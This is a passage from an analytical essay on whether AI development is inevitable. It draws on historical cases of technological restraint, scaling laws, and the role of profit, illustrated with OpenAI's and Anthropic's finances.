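Watters's account of what the two wrote is partly unfair, and she conceded that her reading might be ungenerous. She said they treated AI as one more "mundane" technology, a view they had explicitly denied a year earlier. The book had also distinguished AI that works from AI that cannot. But she identified a real gap. They think society can choose how to adapt to AI and how quickly, but they say much less about whether a school or a hospital should want it at all. They state flatly that AI "is not going away". Gebru and colleagues made a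 similar complaint when they objected to the word "adapt" in the pause letter.

The difference matters most when some people decide whether others will adopt AI. If a university buys a chatbot for every student, a theory of slow diffusion predicts that many students will take years to use it well. Watters wants students and teachers to be able to refuse the chatbot before the university signs the contract.

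### Three narratives and a shared habit

Critics, like the industry, may tend to treat AI as inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto-style text from each of three camps. The existential risk text is *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt work on superintelligence. The text for accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible, is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). The critics' text is DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022).

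The researchers read each text for four things: its vision of the future, its view of society and its values, the role it gives to science and technology, and its view of how much power people have over the outcome. The texts differed widely on the first three. MIRI fears extinction, Andreessen expects abundance, and DAIR wants technology that is accountable to marginalised communities. Only DAIR treated a decision not to build something as a principled choice.

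Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts present the future as fixed unless people take the action each recommends. MIRI predicts catastrophe without a global "off switch". Andreessen thinks free markets lead to prosperity and regulators can only get in the way, while DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities organise against it. Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three stories narrow the options governments consider. They added that some critical scholars see harm as so deeply embedded in AI that reform looks futile.

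The finding about DAIR seems overstated. "This will happen unless we act" is a warning that assumes people can change the outcome, so it is not deterministic. The charge of futility rests on the study's reading of earlier books on race and technology, not on the DAIR text. The same passage describes the critics as supporters of regulation who influenced the EU's AI Act, which suggests they did not think reform was pointless. With one text per camp, the study cannot show how common these attitudes are, and Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open how such stories reach policymakers.

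Their warning does apply to some critics, though. Bailey and Mansouri come fairly close to treating regulation as a lost cause, and a legislator who believed them might not bother to improve it. As a remedy, Oldenburg and Papyshev propose to keep watching how AI systems perform in practice and change the rules accordingly. Narayanan and Kapoor could easily accept this, but for someone who thinks AI is irredeemable, it would only mean closer monitoring of something that should not be there.

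| | A pause | Reform | Whether AI works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Opposed the 2023 letter; think restrictions on building AI buy a few months at most | Favour it, mainly to make society more resilient | Often useful and improving quickly, but unreliable and slow to change society |
| AI Now Institute | Called the 2023 letter a distraction from enforcement | Favours strict rules, competition policy, worker organising and local control over data centres | Often not, but corporate power is a problem either way |
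| Bailey and Mansouri | A temporary halt would not answer their objection to AI itself | Expect regulation to fall short; look to strikes, lawsuits and direct action | Their objection that AI displaces public deliberation applies either way |
| Watters | Rejects the predictions of doom behind many calls for one | Does not trust the technology industry to define or fix the problems | Not as advertised, but AI is a problem for society either way |

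## Whether technologies follow a fixed path

Anyone who calls AI inevitable relies on a theory of how technology develops. Barnett and colleagues stated theirs explicitly, arguing that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. Historians and sociologists have debated such theories for decades, mostly using older technologies such as guns, bicycles and machine tools, whose outcomes are already known.

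### Theories of technological change

Strong determinists think technology develops entirely by its own logic. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a weaker version in which society also influences technology, but less than technical momentum does.

The best evidence for determinism comes from long trends. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, listed several in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. For decades engineers fitted more transistors onto chips at a steady rate. Transport kept getting faster and materials more durable.

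Social constructionists study individual inventions and find that people disagree about what an invention is for. The standard example is the bicycle, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker analysed in 1984. In the 1870s the usual bicycle had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride, while many women and older men saw it as easy to fall off. Makers tried many designs because each group wanted a different problem solved. Air-filled tyres were introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them started winning. After that, people who wanted speed and people who wanted safety could accept the same low-wheeled bicycle. Pinch and Bijker called this settling of a dispute "closure". For years the groups had not agreed on what made a bicycle better, which is a difficulty for a determinist who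 could say that the better design simply won.

Path dependence means that early choices tend to become harder to reverse. Jedlička's example is the width of railway tracks, or gauge. Parliament settled a dispute between rival British gauges in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones in the United States.

An inferior design can win if enough people happen to choose it early. Suppose design A is worth 10 to each new user and design B is worth 12, and either is worth 1 more for every person who already uses it. If the first five people choose A, the sixth will also choose A, because it is now worth 15 and B is still worth 12. Each later user has an even stronger reason to choose A. If the first five had chosen B, the sixth would have got 17 instead of 15.

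Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people probably overstate path dependence, because the path society took was often the most practical one. He said researchers had some of the main ideas behind neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody was likely to make the breakthrough fairly soon. His argument, like Barnett and colleagues', is compatible with a delay of several years.

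In a 2015 paper, Dafoe tried to explain the long-term trends without supposing that technology has a will of its own. He argued that most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain a military or economic advantage. The others then have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over time, competition selects the technologies that make their users stronger, even if nobody likes the way of life that results. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Dafoe responds to this old metaphor by saying that competition "forces us through".

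His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Within about 15 years the regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

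Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan lost the technology of firearms, since lords kept arsenals and farmers kept guns to scare off animals. But the country did fall far behind and could not keep the Americans out. Its restraint still lasted about two centuries. Japan was an island and had no strong rival nearby for most of that time, so the pressure Dafoe describes took a very long time to arrive.

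Competition between countries may therefore mainly affect how fast technologies are adopted. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that leaders bring in policies to speed up adoption when they fear attack or coercion by other countries. If they are right, adoption should slow when countries feel safer, which gives diplomacy some influence over the pace.

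Dafoe thinks determinists and constructionists can both be right at different scales. Someone who studies one workshop for ten years will see people making choices, while someone who studies whole civilisations over centuries will see the less competitive choices disappear. The dispute over AI is mostly about the next few years or decades, which is closer to the scale at which choices are visible.

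### The machine tools the Air Force paid for

The historian David Noble, whose work Watters drew on, wrote the best-known case study against determinism, *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011, a reprint of the 1984 book). He described technology as an "evolving range of possibilities from which people choose". He had told much of the story in an earlier essay, *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979).

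Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In the 1940s a skilled machinist guided the cutter with cranks and levers. Car makers could automate their production because they made huge numbers of the same part, but machine shops mostly made small batches of different parts. They needed a machine that could follow new instructions for each job. Engineers found two main ways to write those instructions:

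- **Record-playback.** A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back made identical parts. General Electric (GE), Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed this in 1946 and 1947.
- **Numerical control.** A programmer turned the blueprint into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. The machinist was no longer the source of the program.

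The US Air Force made the decisive choice. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, sold it the idea of numerical control in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine three years later. By 1953 only one toolmaker had invested its own money in the technology. In 1955 the technology's promoters got the Air Force to change its specifications for the machine tools it was stockpiling. The Air Force paid to install and maintain more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its suppliers' factories, and paid the suppliers to learn to use them. According to Noble, the military spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959.

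The Air Force's needs also influenced the design. Its suppliers had little reason to ask for cheap machines, because the government was paying. The Air Force backed a programming language called APT, which could describe very complex shapes but needed large computers and highly trained programmers. APT became the industry standard, and Noble thought this held back simpler languages for about a decade. Small machine shops, which made up most of the industry, could rarely afford the technology.

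Noble gave several reasons for the choice, some of them technical. He conceded that record-playback could not make some of the complicated aircraft parts the Air Force wanted. Numerical control was also expected to save more on templates and on the fixtures that hold a part in place. But he thought management's wish to control the shop floor mattered most. Machinists at GE had led the biggest strike in the company's history in 1946, shortly before its engineers began the automation project. Managers who saw record-playback demonstrated were unimpressed, and one asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do".

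Noble found the same motive in how companies used the machines. He asked two managers in Connecticut why their operators could not write the simpler programs. They said the operators would not understand the settings or the programming language. Noble pointed out that the operators already adjusted similar settings on ordinary machines and could often read the coded tapes. One of the managers then admitted they did not want the operators to do it.

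His critics disputed the economics and the effects on workers. In December 1984 The New York Review of Books printed a letter from B. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool software company in Michigan. Kuttner said about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in small job shops, which had bought them because they were good at making batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He said he had never seen a shop adopt the technology successfully without an experienced machinist in charge of it.

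The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied with a 1983 industry survey. Plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment, so Kuttner's figure looks badly wrong. Those plants also had 60% of all machine tools, which means numerically controlled machines made up no larger a share of the tools in large plants than in small ones. This suggests that the design's early advantage for large firms had largely worn off by 1983 as prices fell.

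Most academic reviewers liked the book, according to *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial article in the journal Technology and Culture. Carroll Pursell predicted that it would become a classic. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble had neglected chronology and economic explanations. The labour historian David Brody wrote the harshest review. He shared Noble's interest in workers' control but thought Noble's dogmatism weakened the argument. He also objected that Noble tended to blur the differences between what the military and the corporations had wanted.

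Better cost data might have settled the economic question, but Noble said that firms rarely checked whether a new machine had paid for itself. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects to automate machine tools in the mid-1950s. Their developers abandoned all four when the expected market failed to appear. This fits Noble's claim that the Air Force had created the American market, but the comparison is rough because Britain's industry differed in other ways too.

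The Air Force's money and management's preferences clearly affected which design won. It is less clear that record-playback would have done as well as numerical control with the same support. Noble's case is good evidence that people can choose between kinds of automation, but because both designs automated the machine tool, it does not show that American industry could have done without automation for long.

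### Technologies that people held back

Supporters of a pause need examples of people deciding to wait or stop. Barnett and colleagues judge such cases by how large and fast the benefits were. It also helps to consider how many people or organisations could have gone ahead, and how easily they could have been caught.

The closest precedent for a pause on research is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop some experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into new bacteria. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and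 relaxed them over the following years, as researchers became more confident the experiments were safe.

The research had large benefits, and companies were soon making human insulin in bacteria. At first only a few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on government grants that officials could withdraw. A secret experiment would have been hard to detect, but a scientist who wanted credit had to publish. The pause also changed the direction of the work, because biologists bred weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

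The Soviet Union was much harder to restrain. It signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then used genetic engineering in a huge secret weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Asilomar rules worked for people who depended on grants and publications, but military laboratories didn't need either.

Supersonic airliners were much easier to monitor, because nobody can hide a sonic boom. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, and Britain and France together had serious programmes to build them. Congress ended funding for the American programme in 1971 after protests about its cost, noise and effect on the atmosphere, although supporters warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. In 1973 the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land. The other programmes continued but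 gained very little. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and the Soviet aircraft carried passengers for less than a year. The potential gain had always been small, because few people would pay so much to save a few hours. The case is a warning about races, since the country that dropped out did better than those that continued. The restraint was not permanent, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban.

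Human cloning has come closest to a complete stop. Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, after 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of babies, and nearly 30 years later nobody has produced a verified human clone. Many fertility clinics have some of the necessary skills and could keep a pregnancy secret, though a DNA test would reveal a clone. But very few people need cloning to have a child, and the risk of miscarriage and deformity is high, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from the law and how much from lack of demand. Researchers have since cloned other animals, including monkeys in 2018.

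Germline editing, which changes the DNA that people pass on to their children, is a weaker success. By 2015 leading scientists had agreed that starting pregnancies with edited embryos would be irresponsible until the safety questions were settled. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A third child was born later, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The tools were cheap, many laboratories had them, and the public learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. The medical benefit is still small for most families, because couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually test embryos instead. Demand might be much greater if editing could one day make children healthier or more intelligent, and a few American start-ups have begun raising money to research embryo editing.

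| | Payoff | Number of actors | Detecting a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | Large, mostly medical; also military | Limited at first, then many | Hard, but scientists wanted to publish | Pause of several months on some experiments, then safety rules |
| **Supersonic airliners** | Small | Three programmes | Very easy | US programme cancelled; rivals built a few aircraft |
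| **Human cloning** | Small | Many clinics, few with all the skills | Hard during pregnancy, easier afterwards | No verified case so far |
| **Germline editing** | Small now, perhaps large later | Many laboratories | Hard before birth | Three known births; prison for the scientist |
| **AI** | Very large, commercial and military, partly immediate | A few companies at the frontier, many more close behind | Fairly easy for the largest training runs; hard for better algorithms and smaller runs | Short halts and delays by single companies in 2026 |

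AI's usefulness seems to be the biggest obstacle to a pause. Companies and armies already benefit from it, so Barnett and colleagues are right that cloning is a poor guide to whether AI can be restrained. It is more encouraging that far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than can edit an embryo, and that very few factories can make the chips needed for training. As training needs less computing power, though, more organisations will be able to do it, and breaches of a pause will become harder to detect.

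Recombinant DNA is the most informative comparison because it also had a large payoff. The pause that succeeded was short and covered a defined list of experiments, and the people who could break it depended on the same funders and journals. A six-month halt at the leading AI companies would be somewhat similar, though the companies compete for money much more fiercely than the biologists did in 1974. A permanent worldwide ban would be more like the weapons treaty that the Soviet Union broke.

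We cannot tell from these four cases how often restraint works, because people cite them when looking for examples of restraint. A fair count would also include the many failures. Jedlička mentions the Luddites and the English farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and he accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Noble was more impressed by such movements and argued that protesters had often delayed new machines for years.

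### Forecasts of AI as theories of history

Many AI experts are sure about what is coming, even though history may leave room for choice. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that experts' disagreements about AI's future are largely disagreements about how technology has changed in the past. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the transformation is certain, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but disagree with the results, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can forecast so far ahead.

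Fisher and Severini trace the strong view to well before modern AI. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" based on the growth of coal output. The writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1983 that machines would soon surpass human intelligence, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later extended the growth of computing power into a law that covered the whole history of the universe. Fisher and Severini find a similar belief in Sam Altman, who wrote in 2021 of exponential progress towards an "unstoppable" future.

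One disagreement is over whether technological progress is exponential or follows an S-curve. Exponential growth continues at a constant rate, while the growth rate on an S-curve falls as the quantity approaches a ceiling. For a quantity *N* with a ceiling *K* and an initial growth rate *r*, the S-curve's growth rate is *r*(1 − *N*/*K*). When *N* is 1% of the ceiling, the rate is still 99% of *r*, so the two curves look almost identical. When *N* is half the ceiling, the rate has halved. People who look only at the early part of the curve can therefore reasonably see either. Kurzweil answers that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating.

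Skeptics also make mistakes when they extrapolate from curves. Theodore Modis, a long-standing opponent of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to early internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini identify three questions that any forecast has to answer: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can usefully predict, and whether innovations will arrive faster than new bottlenecks. They think science cannot settle any of them, which seems too strong for the question about bottlenecks. They cite a 2020 study in which economists found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years, so society has to double its research effort in that time to keep progress steady. AI that did research could supply the extra effort, and METR has since found evidence that it is doing so at Anthropic.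 Evidence from one company does not settle what will happen to the whole economy, but it does bear on the question. The question about biology may also matter less than they suggest, because a machine can change society even if philosophers disagree about whether it is intelligent.

Fisher and Severini's most useful point is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because "enough powerful competitors" came to believe that it was. People who are sure that powerful AI is coming have a strong reason to build it first because, in terms of the race game, they expect to lose more by holding back. Fisher and Severini do not test this claim, and people who believe that AI is profitable would compete in any case. But it does give governments a reason to examine a company's forecast as carefully as its safety plans, especially when the company uses the forecast to explain why it cannot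 slow down.

Jedlička describes how the same belief could work in the opposite direction. He criticises two well-known scenarios, one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose control to AI through damage to the economy, culture and politics. He thinks both are too deterministic because they mostly describe feedback that makes things worse, leave out strikes, protests, elections and laws that might counteract it, and assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere.

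He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This can happen before superhuman AI exists. Predictions of superintelligence could even frighten people into preventing it.

The criticism is fair about how to write scenarios, but it is less convincing as a charge of determinism. A scenario can be meant to persuade people to intervene by describing what happens if nobody does, and Kulveit himself has argued that humanity could get better at coordinating. Jedlička also does not say when resistance would be strong enough to matter. He allows that governments might suppress it, or that a decline could continue for a long time before any revolt. Still, the calls for a pause are an early example of what he describes, as people try to change the path of AI because of what they expect it to become.

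### Direction, pace and stopping

People who deny that AI is inevitable may mean that society can change its direction, change its pace, or stop it. History supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

The evidence that people can shape technology is strongest for its direction. Cyclists with different needs, a military buyer and a group of worried biologists all influenced what engineers and scientists made. Noble's case also suggests how a government could do this deliberately. The Air Force bought the alternative to record-playback in bulk, paid people to learn it and made its language the standard, so it did not have to forbid record-playback. A government could do much the same for the small, specialised models that Gebru favours. On Dafoe's argument, though, a design that leaves its users much weaker than their rivals will need protection for as long as the rivalry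 lasts.

People can also choose how fast to develop a technology, though rivals limit that choice. Biologists paused for months, Japan held back for two centuries, and AI companies chose to halt or delay training several times in 2026. None of these delays required permanent worldwide agreement. But as the Japanese case illustrates, a country can hold back safely only while its rivals are unable or unwilling to take advantage.

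The claim that people could stop AI permanently has much less support. None of these cases is a lasting, worldwide halt to a technology with large and immediate benefits. That does not prove a halt is impossible, since the cases are few and AI differs from all of them. Competition favours technologies that make their users stronger, and an AI system that its owners could not control might not make them stronger. Dafoe himself told 80,000 Hours that a society can be well suited to military and economic competition and still fail because it cannot live within its environment. If governments came to see uncontrolled AI as a danger to whoever built it, they would have much less reason to race for it, but they might need to reach that conclusion before anyone had built it.

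## Whether profit drives the growth of AI models

In 2019 OpenAI's largest language model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Gebru and her coauthors attribute this kind of growth to the profit motive. The AI Now Institute similarly argued that the "bigger-is-better" approach suits the largest technology companies because they control most of the data, computing power and talent it needs. But the approach could suit these companies even if their interests didn't produce it.

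The critics' claim is true only if developers had a real alternative to scale (the computing power, data and model size behind a system). It also requires that, without the prospect of profit, they would have built smaller models or built large ones much more slowly. The rival view is that anyone who wanted capable AI and had enough money, including a university or charity, would have discovered that bigger models worked best.

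### What more computing power buys

The technical case rests on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the best-known ones at OpenAI. They trained a wide variety of language models, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion, and measured each model's loss, or prediction error. Loss fell smoothly as the models, the data and the computing power grew. When developers made the best use of computing power *C*, the loss was approximately

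*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

where *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much computing power, which is about a million times.

A small fall in loss can be a noticeable improvement, even though these returns sound poor. For example, cutting a model's loss by 11%, from 3 to about 2.67, lowers its perplexity (in effect, the number of words it is choosing among) from about 20 to 14.5.

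Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape mattered very little. One model with 6 layers reached a loss within 3% of a much narrower one with 48 layers. Because enlarging a model gave a much more predictable gain than rearranging it, this was a strong practical argument for scale. However, nearly all the models they trained were transformers, the design behind most language models, so their experiments could not rule out that another approach to AI would have done as well.

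The 2020 figures are now out of date. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same computing power. They also added a constant to the formula, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains as the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann's team estimated this part at 1.69 on their data, so a model with a loss of 3 could never reach 1.5. But their formula implies that halving the removable part takes only about 90 times as much computing power.

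Two later changes matter more. Developers now get large gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture, as Kaplan pointed out in his reply to OpenAI. They also need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed had halved about every eight months, which would reduce it by a factor of about 23 in three years. Companies could have used that saving to build equally good models for much less money, but they spent more and built better ones.

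According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), nobody has fully explained why loss follows a power law. Even a complete explanation would leave the critics' question open, because a scaling law can help a developer estimate the cost of reducing loss but doesn't explain why anyone wanted to spend so much on it. For example, if a training run costs $10 million and costs rise in line with computing power, the next 11% cut in loss costs another $90 million, and the one after that another $900 million.

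### The 2021 argument against larger models

About a year after the scaling experiments, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether ever larger language models were necessary. Bender, Gebru and their coauthors first considered environmental harm and expense. They cited a 2019 estimate that a training process in which software searched for the best model design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They worried that high costs would shut out researchers without rich sponsors, and that the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit from models built mainly for English.

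Google researchers calculated later in 2021 that the estimate was about 88 times too high for the search Google had run. But the paper was right about the direction of energy use. The International Energy Agency put data centres at about 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024 and expected their consumption to double by 2030, mostly because of AI.

The paper's second objection was that companies were collecting more text than anyone could inspect or document, and that a large collection is not necessarily varied. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two thirds of American Reddit users were men. Kaplan and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on an extended version of the same collection. Later evidence has supported this objection. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the data it used to train GPT-4. In 2023, Stanford researchers found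 more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a collection of links to over five billion images that developers had used to train image generators.

Bender, Gebru and their coauthors thought the race to build larger models was drawing researchers away from work on how language conveys meaning and from methods that need less data. A 2023 study in Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which AI Now cites, measured companies' growing dominance of AI research. In 2004 about 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry, and by 2020 about 70% did. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

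The critics would expect those numbers, but the numbers would look much the same if scale were simply the best method and only companies could afford it. Much of the 2021 paper is about whether larger models are worth their costs rather than why companies build them. Its argument about costs and data can be right even though larger models have since improved far more than the phrase "stochastic parrot" suggests.

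### Which came first at OpenAI

OpenAI seems to have decided to scale its models before it had a commercial plan. If profit caused the growth of models, the plan should have come first, or at least at the same time.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it had learned firsthand that "the most dramatic AI systems use the most computational power". It had therefore decided to scale up much faster than planned and would need billions of dollars. To raise the money, it set up a "capped-profit" company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

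That July OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft to build computing systems that would "scale to AGI". Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called the sum petty cash compared with what OpenAI expected to need. OpenAI acknowledged that it could cover its costs by building a product but said that this "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). When an interviewer asked Altman a few months earlier how OpenAI would make money, he said "we have no idea" and that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, before it had a significant business.

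This is OpenAI's own account, and the company had reason to present the change as a technical necessity, since it could enrich its staff and investors. In *AI Generated Business*, a report for AI Now, the journalist Brian Merchant (2024) doubts that the founders were ever as altruistic as they seemed. He points out that technology billionaires and Amazon's cloud business provided the early funding, and he thinks Elon Musk wanted to hold back Google, which then led the field.

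Merchant's best document is an email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen, someone other than Google should do it first. The email shows rivalry with Google but doesn't mention money. It is also a clear example of the self-fulfilling belief in inevitability that Fisher and Severini describe.

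Since then commerce has become much more important. OpenAI needed products partly to pay for computing power, and investors who had paid for one generation of models expected a return from the next. In February 2026 the company began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had once called a last resort (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Even if the wish for scale came first, the company now has to earn money to keep scaling.

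### What the companies earn and what they have promised to spend

Anthropic published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue for July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is still private, but it gave investors some figures for the same quarter, which Dina (2026) collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

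| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Known spending commitments | $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure | Includes $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services, agreed in October 2025 |

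The two columns are only roughly comparable. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Adjusted figures also leave out costs such as employees' shares and charges for a charitable donation programme. With those included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

In 2025 AI Now wrote that no profitable uses of AI exist "or are even on the horizon". Anthropic's filing contradicts this, showing an operating profit of $974 million for April to June 2026. The company blamed its loss in the following quarter mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. OpenAI fits AI Now's description better, because it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter.

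Anthropic's spending commitments are the best evidence that commercial expectations now sustain the growth of models. They equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although only $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Signing such contracts makes sense only if a company expects its sales to grow enormously. The $104 billion net loss Anthropic reported for the first nine months of the year is less informative than it looks because $94 billion of it was an accounting charge related to financing agreements.

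An AI company's losses can be another company's income. Prior (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. AI Now argues that cloud providers benefit from the boom in data centres even if the boom in AI fails. That is only partly true of Microsoft, which is a major shareholder in OpenAI and did not disclose its profit on these sales. Still, anyone who looks for the profit motive only in the AI laboratories may miss the companies that earn the most from scale.

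Almost any financial result could fit the theory that profit drives the growth of AI models, which makes this evidence hard to interpret. If an AI company makes money, profit must be the motive, and if it loses money, it must be investing for later profit. The accounts show that lenders and investors who want their money back now fund the growth of models, but not what the people running the companies would do if they had to choose between profit and scale.

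### AGI as a business story

Investors have to wait for that money, and the AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI persuades them to. If a machine that can do almost any job always seems close, current losses look small and each rival's spending becomes a reason to spend more. Merchant adds that in OpenAI's early years, the promise of AGI took the place of a business model.

The institute's evidence includes OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. Under their partnership, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the two companies had added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its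 earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

AI Now shortened this to the statement that AGI is when AI can create $100 billion in profits. As The Decoder pointed out, that leaves out the requirement that the systems also outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The financial test protected OpenAI's main investor, whom OpenAI could otherwise have cut off by declaring AGI early. The test is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's scientists believed about intelligence. It is better evidence of who had priority, because under the contract OpenAI could not have declared AGI until its systems could generate enough profit to pay investors in full.

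The test did not last. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

AI Now also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, companies have been offering investors a false prospect. But larger models can be worth building even if they don't lead to AGI, and Anthropic's customers seem to be paying for coding tools that work now.

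Grand promises do not require a profit motive either. In 1973 John McCarthy said he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" when he was trying to get money for a 1956 summer study. The Rockefeller Foundation, a charity, funded the study.

### Telling the drivers apart

Profit has at least three rivals as an explanation: scale works, founders believe in superintelligence, and states compete. Each has some independent support.

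BLOOM is the clearest sign that scale attracts people who have nothing to sell. More than a thousand researchers built this language model in 2022 on a publicly funded French supercomputer. They wanted an open model that scientists could study and took more care over their data than most companies did, but they still chose 176 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of GPT-3. The example is imperfect because the company Hugging Face coordinated the project and the researchers were partly responding to OpenAI. Frontier companies have since far surpassed such projects, which suggests that researchers on public projects may want scale but cannot easily pay for it.

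AI Now illustrates the role of states with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Reagan administration launched in the 1980s to advance AI. The government hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. It spent about $1 billion, largely betting that more computing power and data would bring progress, and the programme failed by its own standards. So rivalry between countries can produce a push for scale with little help from consumer markets. However, Anthropic alone has promised to spend 70 times as much in the next 12 months, before adjusting for inflation. Governments now encourage AI companies and protect them from foreign rivals, but private money pays for most of the growth.

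Belief in superintelligence is the hardest motive to measure. Altman's 2015 email and OpenAI's reluctance to build products in 2019 suggest that it mattered early on. By 2026, a founder who believes in superintelligence and one who wants to be rich have nearly the same reasons to buy more chips, so we can learn little about their motives from those purchases.

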